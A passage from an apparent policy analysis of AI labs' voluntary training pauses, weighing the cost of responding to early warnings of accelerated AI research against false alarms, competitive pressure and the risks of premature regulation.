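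Competitors meanwhile kept releasing models, including four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Amodei described the six-week delay as very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Google used those weeks to catch up, Anthropic's delay made its own next model safer but did little to slow the field. OpenAI has the same complaint about its September pause, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage when it had no way of knowing whether other companies were being equally careful. Both companies therefore want common rules, as one would also expect of firms that do not want to be slower than their rivals.

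### False alarms and missed warnings

A response is worth making if p × H is greater than C, where p is the chance of serious harm without the response, H is the harm it would prevent, and C is its cost. Suppose the chance that AI progress has really accelerated is 20%, and an analyst uses Ho and colleagues' quick detection method, which has a 38% false alarm rate. If the method catches every real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance to about 40%. If one in ten real accelerations would lead to serious harm, p is about 4%, and any response that costs less than 1/25 of the harm it would prevent is justified.

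Most early responses would pass this test easily. For example, a 14-day wait would lose about three days of progress if the new model speeds up research by a fifth. A long halt across the industry is harder to justify, because it would delay medical and scientific benefits as well as profits, and one alarm may not make p high enough.

Some of these losses are also easier to undo than others. Anthropic can start its training run in January, six weeks late. A company that has handed its research to AI for a year may no longer employ anyone who understands it well enough to take it back. A bad law falls in between, because legislatures can repeal it but usually act slowly. Karnofsky warns that premature regulation could obstruct progress for poor reasons, while Fist and colleagues fear that a public backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. They recommend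 that any measure taken now should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.

Each false alarm makes the next alarm easier to dismiss, and a company that pauses three times without finding a problem may not pause a fourth time. It would help to say in advance how often an alarm is likely to be wrong. Weather forecasters do this when they give a 30% chance of rain, so people don't treat a dry day as a false alarm. Setting an end date for a temporary measure helps in a similar way. Anthropic's delay lasts until January, when the company must decide whether its security has improved enough to go ahead.
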